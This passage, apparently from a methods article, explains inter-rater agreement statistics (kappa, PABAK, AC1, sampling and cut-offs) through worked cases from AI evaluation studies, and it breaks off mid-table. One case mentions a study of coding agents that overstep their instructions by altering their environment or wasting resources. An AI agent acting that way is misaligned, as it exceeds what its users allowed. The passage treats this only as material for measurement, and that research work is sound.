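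As the previous section showed, unequal frequencies also limit how high kappa can go. Two raters can match on a label no more often than the one who uses it less. The person and the model can therefore match on at most 20% of the responses as yes and 50% as no, so P_o can't exceed 0.70. The highest possible kappa is

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

which is the value they reached. Some researchers divide kappa by its maximum, which here would give a perfect score of 1 to raters who disagreed on 60 responses. The maximum is more useful as a diagnosis. If kappa is low but close to its maximum, the raters mainly disagree about how often to say yes. If it is far below, they disagree about which items have the feature.

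The limit can be severe for rare features. If one rater marks 4 of 200 items and the other marks 12, kappa can't exceed 0.48, even if the 12 include all 4.

### Experts who almost never found a mistake

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in the reasoning of AI agents as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and marked the links between steps. Three experts then judged whether each label was correct in 25 records of agents carrying out scientific tasks. The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels on average, but their mean kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the experts judging most labels correct, and give PABAK, which was 0.853, as a better measure.

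These averages cover six comparisons, since each pair of reviewers has one figure for steps and one for links. Four of the six kappas are slightly negative, and all four involve reviewer 2. The published percentages reveal how many labels each reviewer rejected:

| | Steps rejected | Links rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 39 of 543 | 56 of 433 |
| Reviewer 2 | 4 of 542 | 1 of 433 |
| Reviewer 3 | 3 of 416 | 14 of 343 |

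The negative kappas mean that neither of the other reviewers rejected any of the five labels that reviewer 2 rejected. Reviewer 2 agreed with reviewer 1 on 92.1% of the steps, slightly less than the 92.8% that someone would have reached by accepting every label without reading it.

Reviewers 1 and 3 had more in common. Their kappa for steps was 0.197, and the figures imply that reviewer 1 rejected all three steps that reviewer 3 rejected, and 23 others. This was the highest kappa they could reach given how often each of them rejected a step. They seem to have recognised some of the same mistakes, but reviewer 1 was much stricter.

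The experts thus accepted most of the model's labels, and PABAK reflects this. The low kappas reflect how little evidence this agreement provides that the experts shared a standard for what makes a label wrong. The agreement also tests the definitions of "hypothesis" or "evidence" only indirectly, because the experts judged labels the model had already assigned.

### Violations that nobody found twice

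*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case, with even fewer positives. It studied coding agents that overstep their instructions and used language models to judge some kinds of misbehaviour from the agents' logs. To check the judges, three people labeled 200 runs, and the majority label for each run served as the human answer. "File Read" below means that an agent failed to read files it needed or read files it didn't need. "Environment Integrity" covers unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, and "Resource Exhaustion" covers waste, such as repeating a failing command.

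| Feature | Model | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Read | Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| File Read | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 0.08 |
| Environment Integrity | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Environment Integrity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Resource Exhaustion | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Resource Exhaustion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 |

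Do and colleagues attribute the negative kappas to the prevalence paradox, because agents rarely damaged their environment or wasted resources in many of the tasks. For each of these two features, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the people disagreed on 4 of the 200 runs. Kappa can then be just below zero only if they never flagged the same run, so the four disagreements include every violation that either side reported. Gemini-3-Flash also never flagged the same run as the people for either feature.

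Another judge in the study, Deepseek-V3.2, agreed with the people on only 48% of the runs for Resource Exhaustion, and its kappa was 0.01. It must have flagged about 100 runs that the people considered acceptable. By kappa alone, it looks no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with the people on 98% of the runs. Neither judge showed any ability to pick out the runs that people flagged, but Deepseek-V3.2 would also produce many false alarms.

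The people flagged at most three runs for each of these features, so the sample can't show whether the definitions are reliable. If the people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each flagged two different runs, kappa would have risen from −0.01 to 0.39 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged one of the people's runs as well as its own two. Judging from the File Read figures for Gemini-3-Flash, roughly one run in seven received the less common label, which was enough for a high kappa and a clear difference between the two models.

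Do and colleagues also read the judges' explanations and found that most disagreements occurred in runs with very long logs. They suspect that the models lost track of an agent's resource use as the log grew. If so, the raters had real difficulty with some items, which the skewed label frequencies do not explain.

### Separate agreement on "yes" and "no"

The simplest remedy is to report agreement on yes and no separately. Positive agreement is the share of all yes labels, from both raters, that the other rater matched. In the 200-response table from the previous section, the raters shared 30 yeses and had 30 disagreements, so positive agreement is (2 × 30) / (2 × 30 + 30) = 0.67. Negative agreement, calculated the same way from the 140 shared noes, is (2 × 140) / (2 × 140 + 30) = 0.90. The overall agreement of 85% does not show that the raters agreed less on yes than on no.

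Raters who said yes at random to 22.5% of the items would have a positive agreement of about 0.225. Correcting the observed positive agreement of 0.67 for this baseline gives (0.667 − 0.225) / (1 − 0.225) = 0.57, which is Scott's pi. Correcting negative agreement for chance gives the same value. When both raters say yes equally often, pi equals kappa, so kappa is positive agreement corrected for chance.

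This supports the argument that a low kappa on a rare feature is often a correct warning. If raters rarely say yes, the chance baseline for positive agreement is close to zero, so kappa can be low only if positive agreement is low too. In the model with 90% accuracy and 5% prevalence, a second rater says yes to only 36% of the responses the first rater marked yes. Anyone studying the responses marked yes should know this, and they can't learn it from the 82% overall agreement.

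The argument is strongest when the sample contains enough positives to show a pattern. In the study of AI scientists, positive agreement between reviewers 1 and 2 is zero. Reviewer 1 rejected 95 labels and reviewer 2 rejected none, which is good evidence that they applied different standards. Positive agreement is also zero between the people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on environment violations, but that figure is based on only four flagged runs. Reports should therefore give the number of yeses from each rater along with the percentages.

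### Coefficients that stay high

In the simple model, PABAK does not depend on prevalence. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, it is 0.64 whether the feature occurs in 50% or 1% of the items. PABAK might therefore be a reasonable choice for comparing raters' skill across different samples.

That stability depends on raters recognising the presence and absence of the feature equally well. Suppose a feature occurs in 2% of items, and each rater misses half of the true cases but has a specificity of 0.99. Their observed agreement is 97% and PABAK is 0.94, but kappa is 0.24. Researchers who screened definitions by PABAK would accept this one even though raters using it miss half of the true cases.

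*Factors affecting intercoder reliability* (2013) used simulations to compare agreement indices and found that Maxwell's RE was more robust to prevalence and rater bias than kappa, pi, alpha and AC1. For two labels, Maxwell's RE is 2 × P_o − 1, the same as PABAK and S. An index that depends only on percentage agreement will naturally do well in a test of robustness to prevalence, but it doesn't solve the problem of missed positives.

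AC1 has a better rationale than PABAK because it allows for raters who are certain about most items, but it works less well when nearly every item is an easy "no". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the human raters on environment violations, AC1 would be 0.98, even though they never both marked the same item as a violation. The value is high because they rarely disagreed, but it isn't evidence that they would recognise the same violation.

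A researcher who switches from kappa to AC1 also needs a different cut-off, chosen in advance. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* reports on four pairs of raters who diagnosed schizoid personality disorder, with agreement between 88% and 100%. For one pair, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, which the paper classed as "moderate" and "substantial" respectively on a verbal scale designed for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using kappa's scale for AC1, because values of the two coefficients are not comparable.

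### Samples with more positives

If positives are too scarce, the researcher can use an enriched sample, which contains a larger share of items with the feature than the full collection does. In the simple model, raising the prevalence from 5% to 50% raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.64, with the same raters and the same wording.

The kappa of 0.64 from the enriched test describes how well raters can tell whether the feature is present when presence and absence are both common, which is useful for judging the wording. The kappa of 0.25 describes how reproducible the labels will be in the full collection, where most items lack the feature and any of them could get a false yes. A definition may therefore be clear enough to pass the enriched test and still produce unreliable positives in the full collection.

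The result also depends on how the researcher finds the extra positives. A search for "I might be wrong" will find obvious expressions of uncertainty. If the rest of the sample is plainly confident answers, raters will agree on nearly all of it without ever having to judge a polite "I think" or advice to see a doctor. The sample should include such near misses, because raters rely most on the definition's wording when they classify them.

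Another method is to have one rater, A, label the full collection and then sample equal numbers of A's yeses and noes. This doesn't necessarily raise kappa. When two raters say yes equally often, kappa is the share of A's yeses that B also labels yes, minus the share of A's noes that B labels yes. In the example with 5% prevalence, those shares are 50/140 (0.36) and 90/860 (0.10), and the difference is 0.25. Drawing 100 of A's yeses and 100 of A's noes leaves both shares the same on average, so kappa stays at about 0.25. The estimate is more precise, though, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about 28 of A's yeses.

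If the researcher records how many items each group contained before sampling, they can weight the results back to the full collection. With 1,400 yeses and 8,600 noes from rater A, for example, each sampled yes stands for 14 items and each sampled no for 86. The weighted counts estimate the table the two raters would have produced by labelling all 10,000 items, and the researcher can use them to estimate kappa and positive agreement for the full collection.

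Without that step, agreement on a balanced sample is easy to misread. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for example, required more than 90% agreement on a set designed so that about half the examples contained the concept being tested, such as envy. Suppose a model reaches exactly 90% on such a set, with errors equally frequent in both directions, and then labels 1,000 new texts, 20 of which contain the concept. At the same error rates, it would find 18 of the 20 and wrongly mark 98 others, so about five of every six texts it marked would not contain the concept.

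## How is a screen carried out, and how high must kappa be?

A researcher can raise kappa without improving a definition, either by rewording it until two raters agree on the items at hand or by leaving out the items they disagreed on. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can also let almost any definition pass. Most steps in a reliability screen exist to prevent these shortcuts.

### From draft to tested definition

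To screen the earlier definition "The response expresses uncertainty about its own answer", with yes and no as the permitted answers, the researcher starts with a pilot. Two people label perhaps 30 responses and then discuss their disagreements. Suppose one of them counts a polite "I think" as uncertainty and the other doesn't. The researcher adds a sentence saying whether it counts, with an example of a response that meets the definition and one that doesn't, and tries the new wording on a few more responses. Kappa matters little at this stage, since the pilot is meant to expose disagreements while the wording can still change.

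Once further responses stop producing new kinds of disagreement, the researcher freezes the definition. This fixes the instructions, the examples and the permitted answers, and for a model rater also the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of questions in each prompt. When Russell and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash all their narrative questions about a story at once, it answered only 68.4% of them on average, compared with 95.4% when each prompt covered one aspect of narrative. In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model and company blog posts. The model answered nearly every question either way, but agreement between the two sets of answers was only 0.774. A definition tested in one format therefore needs retesting before use in the other.

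The raters then label new items, because agreement on the pilot items partly reflects wording that was fitted to them. The same problem arises when researchers revise a prompt until the model matches human labels, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did. If a researcher tests every revision on the same examples, the final percentage will be somewhat too high, and only unused examples can show by how much.

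Raters work separately. Ideally, they don't know where an item comes from, because a rater who expects a certain model to hedge may find more hedges in its responses. The sample needs enough items with and without the feature, for the reasons given in the previous section.

For each feature, the researcher then reports the table of counts, kappa and an interval that shows how precise kappa is. The researcher next applies a rule written before the labelling. The rule might be to keep definitions with a kappa of at least 0.6, revise those between 0.4 and 0.6, and drop the rest. It should also set the minimum number of yeses each rater must give for kappa to count. A revised definition goes through a new pilot and is then tested on new items. For definitions that pass, raters label one more set of new items, and the researcher publishes the kappa from that round.

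### How two large studies chose their features

Few studies with hundreds of features follow all these steps. For *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues set aside 600 stories, six for each of 100 writing prompts. GPT-5.1 proposed 408 candidate features in three rounds, based on comparisons of the stories' summaries. The features covered ten aspects of narrative, such as plot and setting.

To remove duplicates, Russell and colleagues used a model that converts each feature's text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. They grouped features whose similarity reached 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical, and kept one from each group. This left the 304 features they used. Removing duplicates doesn't address ambiguity, because a vague feature stays in the set if no other feature resembles it.

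Madler adapted this procedure to commercial writing. The material was 2,250 human blog posts from before ChatGPT, each with five versions written by language models. Several further checks reduced the list of features:

| Stage | Features left |
|---|---|
| Candidates from three rounds of discovery | 457 |
| After a check of the wording | 282 |
| After removing duplicates | 266 |
| After removing constant, invalid or unstable answers | 214 |
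| After removing answers that depend on formatting | 203 |

The wording check removed the most definitions. It rejected questions that a reader can't answer from the text alone, that combine several issues, or whose wording needs outside explanation. The most common fault was a list of permitted answers that did not cover every case. When no answer fits, raters have to choose the nearest one and may choose differently, so this check probably removed many definitions that would have had a low kappa. It takes little work because nobody has to label any items.

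Next, Gemini 3.6 Flash applied the remaining features to all 13,500 posts, and to 60 of the posts five times. Based on these answers, Madler dropped 11 features because at least 98% of posts received the same answer, 3 because the model too often gave an answer that wasn't permitted, and 38 because its answers changed too much between runs. The last test measures repeat-run agreement, which shows whether one model is consistent with itself but not whether another reader would choose the same answers.

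The formatting filter addressed a problem that kappa would not have detected. The human posts came from web archives as plain text, while most model-written posts still had headings and bullet points. Madler rescored several hundred posts after changing only their format, and dropped 11 features whose answers shifted by more than a preset limit, including heading depth and the use of numbered lists. Two raters could agree perfectly on the number of headings in a post and still be wrong about the original web page if the archive copy had lost its headings.

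Madler checked the wording of features and filtered out those with constant, invalid or unstable answers without using information about which posts were human-written. Using that information might have favoured features that happened to separate the two groups, which would have made the later finding that the groups differ partly circular. The formatting filter did need it, because Madler reformatted human and model-written posts differently, but this filter removed only features whose answers changed with the format.

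Some screens don't use agreement at all. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare pairs of texts and name the features on which they differ. A statistical model then uses these comparisons to score every text on every feature. For each feature, they calculate a signal-to-noise measure, which is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than estimation error. They also calculate a condition number, which is high when the comparisons do not determine the scores well. A feature fails if its signal-to-noise measure is too low or its condition number is too high. They write the condition number with the Greek letter kappa, but it is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, and a high value is a bad sign. A feature can pass both tests if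 the model interprets it consistently, even if another reader would interpret it differently.

### Nineteen features and twelve posts

Both studies compared human raters, but only after choosing the features. Russell and colleagues had two people make 240 judgements each, spread over 12 stories. Kappa was 0.74 between the two people, and 0.91 and 0.77 between each of them and the model. Each kappa combines judgements on many different features. The study had 304 features, so 240 judgements left at least 64 with no human check.

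Madler followed the same plan and set a minimum kappa of 0.60 before labelling began. Two people answered 20 questions about each of 12 posts, and 19 of those questions are in the final set of 203. They agreed on 94.2% of answers, with a kappa of 0.939. Both had ties to Sitefire, the company Madler runs, which sells a service for making web pages more visible in AI search. People who work together may already share an understanding of what the questions mean, so outsiders might agree less.

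The kappa of 0.939 is almost the same as the percentage agreement, which is unusual. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the expected agreement:

P_e = (P_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.942 − 0.939) / (1 − 0.939) ≈ 0.05

Two people with the same label frequencies would agree by chance at least half the time on a single yes-or-no question. Chance agreement here is only 5% because Madler pooled the answers to all 19 questions in one table before calculating kappa. The shuffle from the previous section then moves one person's answers across questions as well as posts. An answer about how a post ends may be paired with an answer about whether it cites sources, and the two are unlikely to match. If no two questions shared an answer option, chance agreement in the pooled table could not exceed 1/19, or 0.053, even if nearly every post received the same answer to any given question.

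A more informative calculation shuffles answers only within each question. Assuming agreement is still 94.2%, kappa is 0.88 if chance agreement within a question averages 0.5, 0.81 if it averages 0.7, and only 0.42 if it averages 0.9. The published figures don't show which is closest. Lopsided questions may well be common, since Madler's filter removed a feature only when at least 98% of posts received the same answer. A yes-or-no question answered "no" 95% of the time would have passed, and its chance agreement is about 0.9.

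A pooled kappa can also hide a bad question. The two people disagreed on about 13 answers. If all 13 were on the same two questions, they would have agreed on fewer than half of the answers to those questions and on every answer to the other 17, but the pooled kappa would hardly change.

Calculating kappa separately for each question wouldn't solve the problem here, because 12 posts are too few. Two raters whose true rate of agreement is 78% have a 5% chance of agreeing on all 12. If chance agreement on a question is 0.5, 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.56, so a definition that should fail at the 0.60 threshold could still get a perfect result.

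The human check therefore provides evidence that people and the model usually choose the same answers across these 19 questions taken together, but it does not validate each of the 203 features. Testing them all on 100 posts with two raters would take 40,600 labels. A study could instead test only the features that matter most for its conclusions. Madler found that nine features could distinguish human posts from model-written ones with a balanced accuracy of 90.1, compared with 97.0 for the 176 features that do not concern style. Testing those nine the same way would take 1,800 labels.

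### Where the cut-offs come from

Madler's minimum of 0.60 is a common choice, but nobody has derived it from the harm that unreliable labels cause. It resembles a boundary in a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They used these terms to discuss one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

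Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, first published in 1980, is stricter. It recommends relying on variables with a reliability of at least 0.8, and using those between 0.667 and 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. These limits come from a policy he and his colleagues adopted for a 1960s study of television violence. He gave one practical reason for a high standard, which Carletta repeats. If two variables both have a reliability below 0.7, researchers will often fail to find an association between them.

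In 2012, Mary McHugh argued in an introduction to kappa for medical researchers that the older terms for kappa values were too generous for health care, where a wrong label can harm a patient. On her scale, values from 0.60 to 0.79 are only "moderate", and "strong" agreement starts at 0.80. She also squares kappa to estimate what share of the data is reliable, as statisticians square a correlation to find how much variation it explains. But the square of kappa doesn't measure how many labels are correct. In the simple model from the previous section, raters who are right on 90% of items have a kappa of 0.64 when the feature occurs in half of them. Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, although 90% of each rater's labels are correct.

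The same result can therefore get quite different verdicts:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Moderate | Too low | Weak |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Too low | Moderate |
| 0.75 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only | Moderate |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Reliable | Strong |

Cut-offs in automated systems can be lower still. Dunlap and colleagues, for example, kept any trait with a kappa of at least 0.2.

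A better way to choose a cut-off is to start from the intended use. Krippendorff's remark about associations can be made precise with the same simple model, where the raters are equally accurate and make independent errors. In that model, the correlation between one rater's labels and the truth is the square root of kappa. If a researcher looks for a correlation between two features, and the errors on one feature are unrelated to those on the other, then

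observed correlation = true correlation × √(kappa₁ × kappa₂)

With a kappa of 0.6 for both features, a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.18, and the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many items to detect it. With a kappa of 0.8, it shrinks to 0.24, and 1.6 times as many items are enough. A low kappa may be tolerable with 60,000 stories, but not with 100 interviews. More items won't help if raters make more mistakes on one kind of text than on another, because those errors can create a false difference between groups.

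If someone will act on each label, the share of yes labels that are wrong matters more than a correlation. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, kappa was 0.73, which Landis and Koch call "substantial". Yet about one in six of the items that a rater marks yes would not have the feature. That error rate may be acceptable if a person reviews each marked item and unacceptable if a system deletes marked items automatically.

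### How precise is kappa?

Kappa from a sample differs from the value that the same raters would reach on the full collection. A simple approximation of its standard error for two raters is

SE ≈ √[P_o(1 − P_o) / n] / (1 − P_e)

where n is the number of items. The numerator is the ordinary standard error of a percentage. Dividing by 1 − P_e stretches it, because kappa measures agreement on a scale that covers only the range above chance. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa.

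Suppose two raters agree on 82 of 100 items. If chance agreement is 0.5, kappa is 0.64 and the interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.79. If chance agreement is 0.76, as it was for the feature with a prevalence of 5%, kappa is 0.25 and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.56. The second interval is about twice as wide and includes zero. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side of kappa would take about 980 items, compared with about 230 in the first case.

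The formula treats chance agreement as known, although the researcher estimates it from the same labels. It also fails for small samples and near-perfect agreement, where it can give an upper limit above 1 or an interval with no width. A bootstrap is usually safer. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If items come in groups, such as several claims from one paper, the computer should draw whole groups, because items within a group tend to resemble each other and so carry less information than unrelated items would.

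Small samples can make a pass depend on a single label. In another of Madler's checks, the two annotators judged whether each of 40 features concerned style or structure, and passing required a kappa of at least 0.75 with the model. One annotator agreed with the model on 36 of the 40 features and passed with 0.765. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.7. By the formula above, the interval for 0.765 runs from about 0.55 to 0.98.

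### One definition above the line and one below

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set a cut-off, and one of their definitions fell below it. They studied whether papers about the inner workings of language models claim more than their methods can support. Raters placed each claim on two three-level scales. One scale describes the method by whether the researchers only observed the model, intervened in it, or established what would have happened otherwise. The other describes the claim's wording, from "correlates with" through "mediates" to "encodes".

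Seven language models applied the same instructions to 186 claims from 50 papers. Before seeing the data, Joshi and colleagues required a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6 for each definition. The method scale passed at 0.66, but the wording scale failed at 0.56. All seven models gave the same answer for 70% of the methods but only 34% of the wordings.

The intervals make the difference between pass and fail less clear. The method scale's interval runs from 0.53 to 0.77, so its true alpha could be below the 0.6 cut-off. The wording scale's interval runs from 0.48 to 0.62, so its true alpha could be just above 0.6. The result also depends on the cut-off chosen, since both definitions would have failed Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

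Joshi and colleagues reported the failure and kept to their cut-off, but they did not revise the definition and test it again. Their main result, that 53.5% of claims use stronger language than the method supports, depends on subtracting one scale from the other. When each of the seven models applied both scales under identical conditions, the share of such claims ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Whether such claims are a minority or a majority therefore depends on which model assigned the labels.

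### Passing by luck

Sampling error becomes a larger problem when a screen tests many features at once. Suppose 300 definitions each have a true kappa of 0.5 and are tested on enough items to give a standard error of 0.1. None should pass a threshold of 0.6, but that threshold is only one standard error above the true value, so about 16% of them, or about 48 definitions, would pass by chance.

The 48 would have a convincing average kappa of about 0.65, because the screen selects definitions whose samples happened to produce high agreement. If the raters labelled new items, the average would fall back to about 0.5 and only about 8 of the 48 would pass again. First-round kappas are too high on average for definitions that had to exceed a cut-off to be included, so the researcher should retest the surviving definitions on new items and publish the second set of kappas, including those of the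 definitions that fail.

Luck also works in the other direction. If the 300 definitions had a true kappa of 0.7, about 48 would fail.

A stricter rule requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 0.6. With a standard error of 0.1, a definition then needs an observed kappa of about 0.8. This rule rejects almost all definitions with a true kappa of 0.5, but it also rejects about five out of six of those with a true kappa of 0.7. Only more labels can reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. When labels are expensive, the researcher can first use a small sample to remove the clearly bad definitions, then spend most of the budget on the rest.

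The right balance depends on how serious each mistake would be. Some unreliable features are acceptable in a study that explores hundreds of them to find a few ideas worth pursuing. A study that reports how often one particular feature occurs needs that feature's definition to be reliable, and a large sample is practical because there is only one definition to test.

### Removing disputed items

Researchers sometimes raise agreement by removing items instead of changing the definition. In *From "Help" to Helpful*, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) tested how well eleven language models write subject lines for emails to a counselling service. Each model wrote one for each of 23 email conversations, 253 in all. Five counsellors and four language models rated each subject line "good", "fair" or "poor", which gave 2,277 ratings. Steigerwald and Albrecht then applied thresholds for agreement between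 raters, keeping 1,233 ratings and dropping the other 46%. The number kept is exactly nine ratings for each of 137 subject lines, which is consistent with a filter that removed whole subject lines.

Such a filter may help compare the eleven models on cases where the raters agreed. It can't show that "good", "fair" and "poor" are reliable categories, because the filter itself makes agreement among the remaining ratings high.

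Deleting items on which raters disagree can make guesses look reliable. Suppose two raters each label 200 items by tossing a coin. They will agree on about 100, so kappa is about 0. If the researcher deletes 75 of the disagreements, or 37.5% of the items, the raters agree on about 100 of the remaining 125. Observed agreement is now about 0.8, chance agreement is still about 0.5, and kappa is about 0.6, which is high enough to pass. If the researcher deletes all the disagreements, kappa rises to 1.

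With real raters, the deleted items are often the borderline cases where a clear definition matters most. For the uncertainty question, they would include the polite "I think" and the advice to see a doctor. These cases will recur when someone applies the definition to the full collection, but the published kappa will not measure agreement on them.

A researcher may still remove items for reasons unrelated to agreement, such as being cut off or in the wrong language, but it is safest to do so before anyone labels them. If the disagreements show that the definition doesn't suit some kind of item, the researcher can narrow its scope, for example to responses that answer a factual question. This creates a new definition, which the researcher should test on new items, applying the new scope before the raters begin. The report should also state what share of the collection falls outside the scope,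 since the definition can't describe those items.

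## When raters disagree, is the definition at fault?

Disputed items lower kappa, but they are also the best evidence of why raters disagreed. A vague definition is only one possible cause. Others are overlapping categories, a rater misapplying a clear definition, ambiguous items, and errors in the data. Rewording a vague definition can fix it, but won't help if raters disagree because a text is corrupted.

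A single kappa can't separate these explanations. Each one calls for a further comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison to make | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definition | Two people label items from the written definition alone, then label some of them again later | Each person repeats their own labels, but the two differ from each other |
| Overlapping categories | Raters mark every category that applies instead of choosing one | Agreement on each category is higher than agreement on the single choice |
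| A rater who misapplies the definition | A third rater labels the same items from the same instructions | Two raters agree with each other, and both differ from the other one |
| Ambiguous items or missing context | New raters label the disputed items, with and without more context | The same items divide the new raters, or the extra context settles them |
| Faulty data | The researcher sorts disagreements by source, language or batch and checks the originals | Disagreements cluster in one group, and its items contain an error |

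### A second person for each transcript

The study of Compositional Collapse by Beesetty, in which people and a model disagreed about when a model had noticed part of a problem and then dropped it, shows how several of these causes can occur together. The model that classified the failures was Claude Sonnet 5. The native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, judged 142 of the 179 answers to be wrong. They and Sonnet 5 labelled these 142 as follows:

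| | Person: Collapse | Person: no Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 5: Collapse** | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| **Sonnet 5: no Collapse** | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| **Total** | 52 | 90 | 142 |

Sonnet 5 and the human raters agreed on 72 of the 142 transcripts, or 51%, when chance would have produced 46%. Kappa was 0.093 for Collapse, compared with 0.932 for whether the answer was correct. Both labels are common, so rarity can't explain the low value. Sonnet 5 reported Collapse nearly twice as often as the human raters did, which limited kappa to at most 0.46, but kappa was far lower than that mainly because they reported Collapse in different transcripts.

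Either people couldn't apply the category consistently, or Sonnet 5 was the outlier. To find out, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language rate the same 142 transcripts without seeing the earlier labels. The second group gave a definite answer for 121 of them and agreed with the first group on 101 of those. Kappa between the two groups was 0.659, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.79. Neither group was clearly stricter, since the 20 disagreements split 9 to 11. On the same 121 transcripts, Sonnet 5's kappa was 0.074 with the first group and 0.094 with the second.

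The choice of third rater mattered, because the first group of people would have looked like the outlier if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been the only additional rater. That model used Sonnet 5's prompt and reached a kappa of 0.333 with Sonnet 5 but less than 0.1 with either group of people.

### One model with two sets of instructions

It would be unfair to conclude that Sonnet 5 had misapplied the people's definition, because it had received a different one. Beesetty identifies four differences:

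- Sonnet 5's definition covered parts of a problem that a model had "noticed or invented", while the people's covered only parts it had noticed.
- Sonnet 5 had to search every transcript for evidence of several kinds of failure. The people answered one yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
- The people saw a worked example, and Sonnet 5 did not.
- Sonnet 5's instructions told it to judge against the reference answer.

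Beesetty then gave Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the human raters, word for word. On the 106 transcripts where it and both human groups gave definite answers, its kappa with the second group was 0.636, up from 0.147 with the original prompt. It now reported Collapse in 44% of transcripts, close to the human groups' 41% and 42%. The kappa between its new and earlier labels was only 0.197.

The instructions therefore explain most of the gap, but the experiment removed all four differences at once. Restoring them one at a time would show which mattered most. If it was the words "or invented", the original kappa measured agreement between raters who were using different definitions. If it was the search for several failures, the procedure encouraged Sonnet 5 to find something. A low kappa between a person and a model is little evidence about a definition's wording unless both work from the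 same text, examples and permitted answers.

The two groups of people also worked from the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then leaves it out of the last step. They may have agreed partly because this example gave them the same narrow idea of Collapse. Beesetty therefore claims only that people can reproduce the category with this definition and this example.

### Categories that overlap

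Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models, but this result depended on giving each failure a single label. When Sonnet 5 recorded evidence for each category separately, 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one. In 761 of them, the categories were Collapse and Reasoning Drift. Reasoning Drift means that the early steps are correct but a later error affects the rest of the solution. Both descriptions fit a solution that mentions a condition in its second step but fails to apply it in its fifth.

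The classifier chose a label by testing the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse. When Beesetty put Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six orders that could change the result, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

Overlap on this scale would produce a low kappa even between raters who saw the same things in every transcript. Suppose two raters find exactly the evidence that Sonnet 5 found, but one chooses Collapse whenever both categories fit and the other chooses Drift. They would give the same label to only about half of the failures, and kappa would be just under 0.3. The researcher needs a rule about which category takes precedence, or a separate yes-or-no question for each, because a clearer description of either category wouldn't help.

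But overlap does not explain the kappa of 0.093, because the people answered a separate question about Collapse, and the classifier chose Collapse whenever Sonnet 5 had found any evidence of it.

### Puppies without spots

Sorting the disagreements by language revealed a problem in the data. In Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, Sonnet 5 reported Collapse more often than human raters, by 57 to 71 percentage points. In the other eight languages, the differences averaged about zero. This pattern could have suggested that Sonnet 5 was too harsh on languages with less training data.

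The transcripts suggested another explanation for Bengali. In one problem, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", so the text supported an answer of 11%, but the reference answer was still 89%. All twelve models scored zero on this problem in both languages.

Across 32 Bengali and Chinese transcripts, Sonnet 5 reported Collapse in 27, while the two groups of people reported it in 4 and 8. One person, who hadn't been asked about the translation, noted that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the text didn't mention spots. No revision of the definition of Collapse could resolve this disagreement, because Sonnet 5's labels made sense if one trusted the reference answer and the people's made sense if one trusted the text.

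The faulty translations explained only part of the disagreement. When Beesetty excluded this problem in every language, Sonnet 5 reported Collapse 1.17 times as often as the people did, down from 1.81 times. But kappa rose only to 0.180, because Sonnet 5 and the people still reported Collapse in different transcripts.

An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed the error because the translation had kept every number, but it caught a mistranslation in a Chinese problem about vacant apartments that had changed the correct answer from 40 to 500. Incomplete texts also caused all four disagreements about whether an answer was correct. In two of them, the person's copy stopped at about 4,000 characters, before the final answer.

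### Transcripts that were hard to judge

The second group of people answered "unclear" for 21 of the 142 transcripts. With the same instructions, Sonnet 5 answered "unclear" for 26, including 11 of those 21. Chance alone would have produced about four shared transcripts. This overlap suggests that part of the difficulty lay in the transcripts. Someone would have to reread the shared transcripts to find out whether they were borderline or lacked necessary information.

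The kappa of 0.659 between the two groups leaves these 21 transcripts out. The first group had answered no for 18 of them, so the result depends on how the researcher treats "unclear":

| Treatment of "unclear" | Kappa between the two groups |
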